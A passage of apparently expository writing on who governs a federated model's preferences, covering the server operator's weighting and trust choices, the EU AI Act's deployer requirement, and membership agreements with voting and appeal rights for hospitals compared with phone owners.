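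At present, the server's operator decides whose preferences the shared model follows, often without announcing it. The operator chooses how to weight clients, where to clip their updates, which clients to trust and which refusals to train in at the end. A company that trains centrally makes similar choices, but it can read the comparisons it rejects, whereas a federated operator may exclude a community without seeing what its members wanted.

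Even without a central server, someone must decide whose preferences the shared model follows. Jiang and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires an identifiable deployer and that a network of anonymous peers may have none, so they favour known institutions and a small group of auditors. They also ask who should control the server, how to audit contributions for quality and consent, and what recourse a community has if the model harms it. Hospitals could settle these questions in their membership agreement. It could include a published list of requests the model must always refuse, a vote on changes, and a right of appeal for members whose updates the server rejects. Millions of phone owners have no such agreement, and most will not know when a rule has discarded their preferences.
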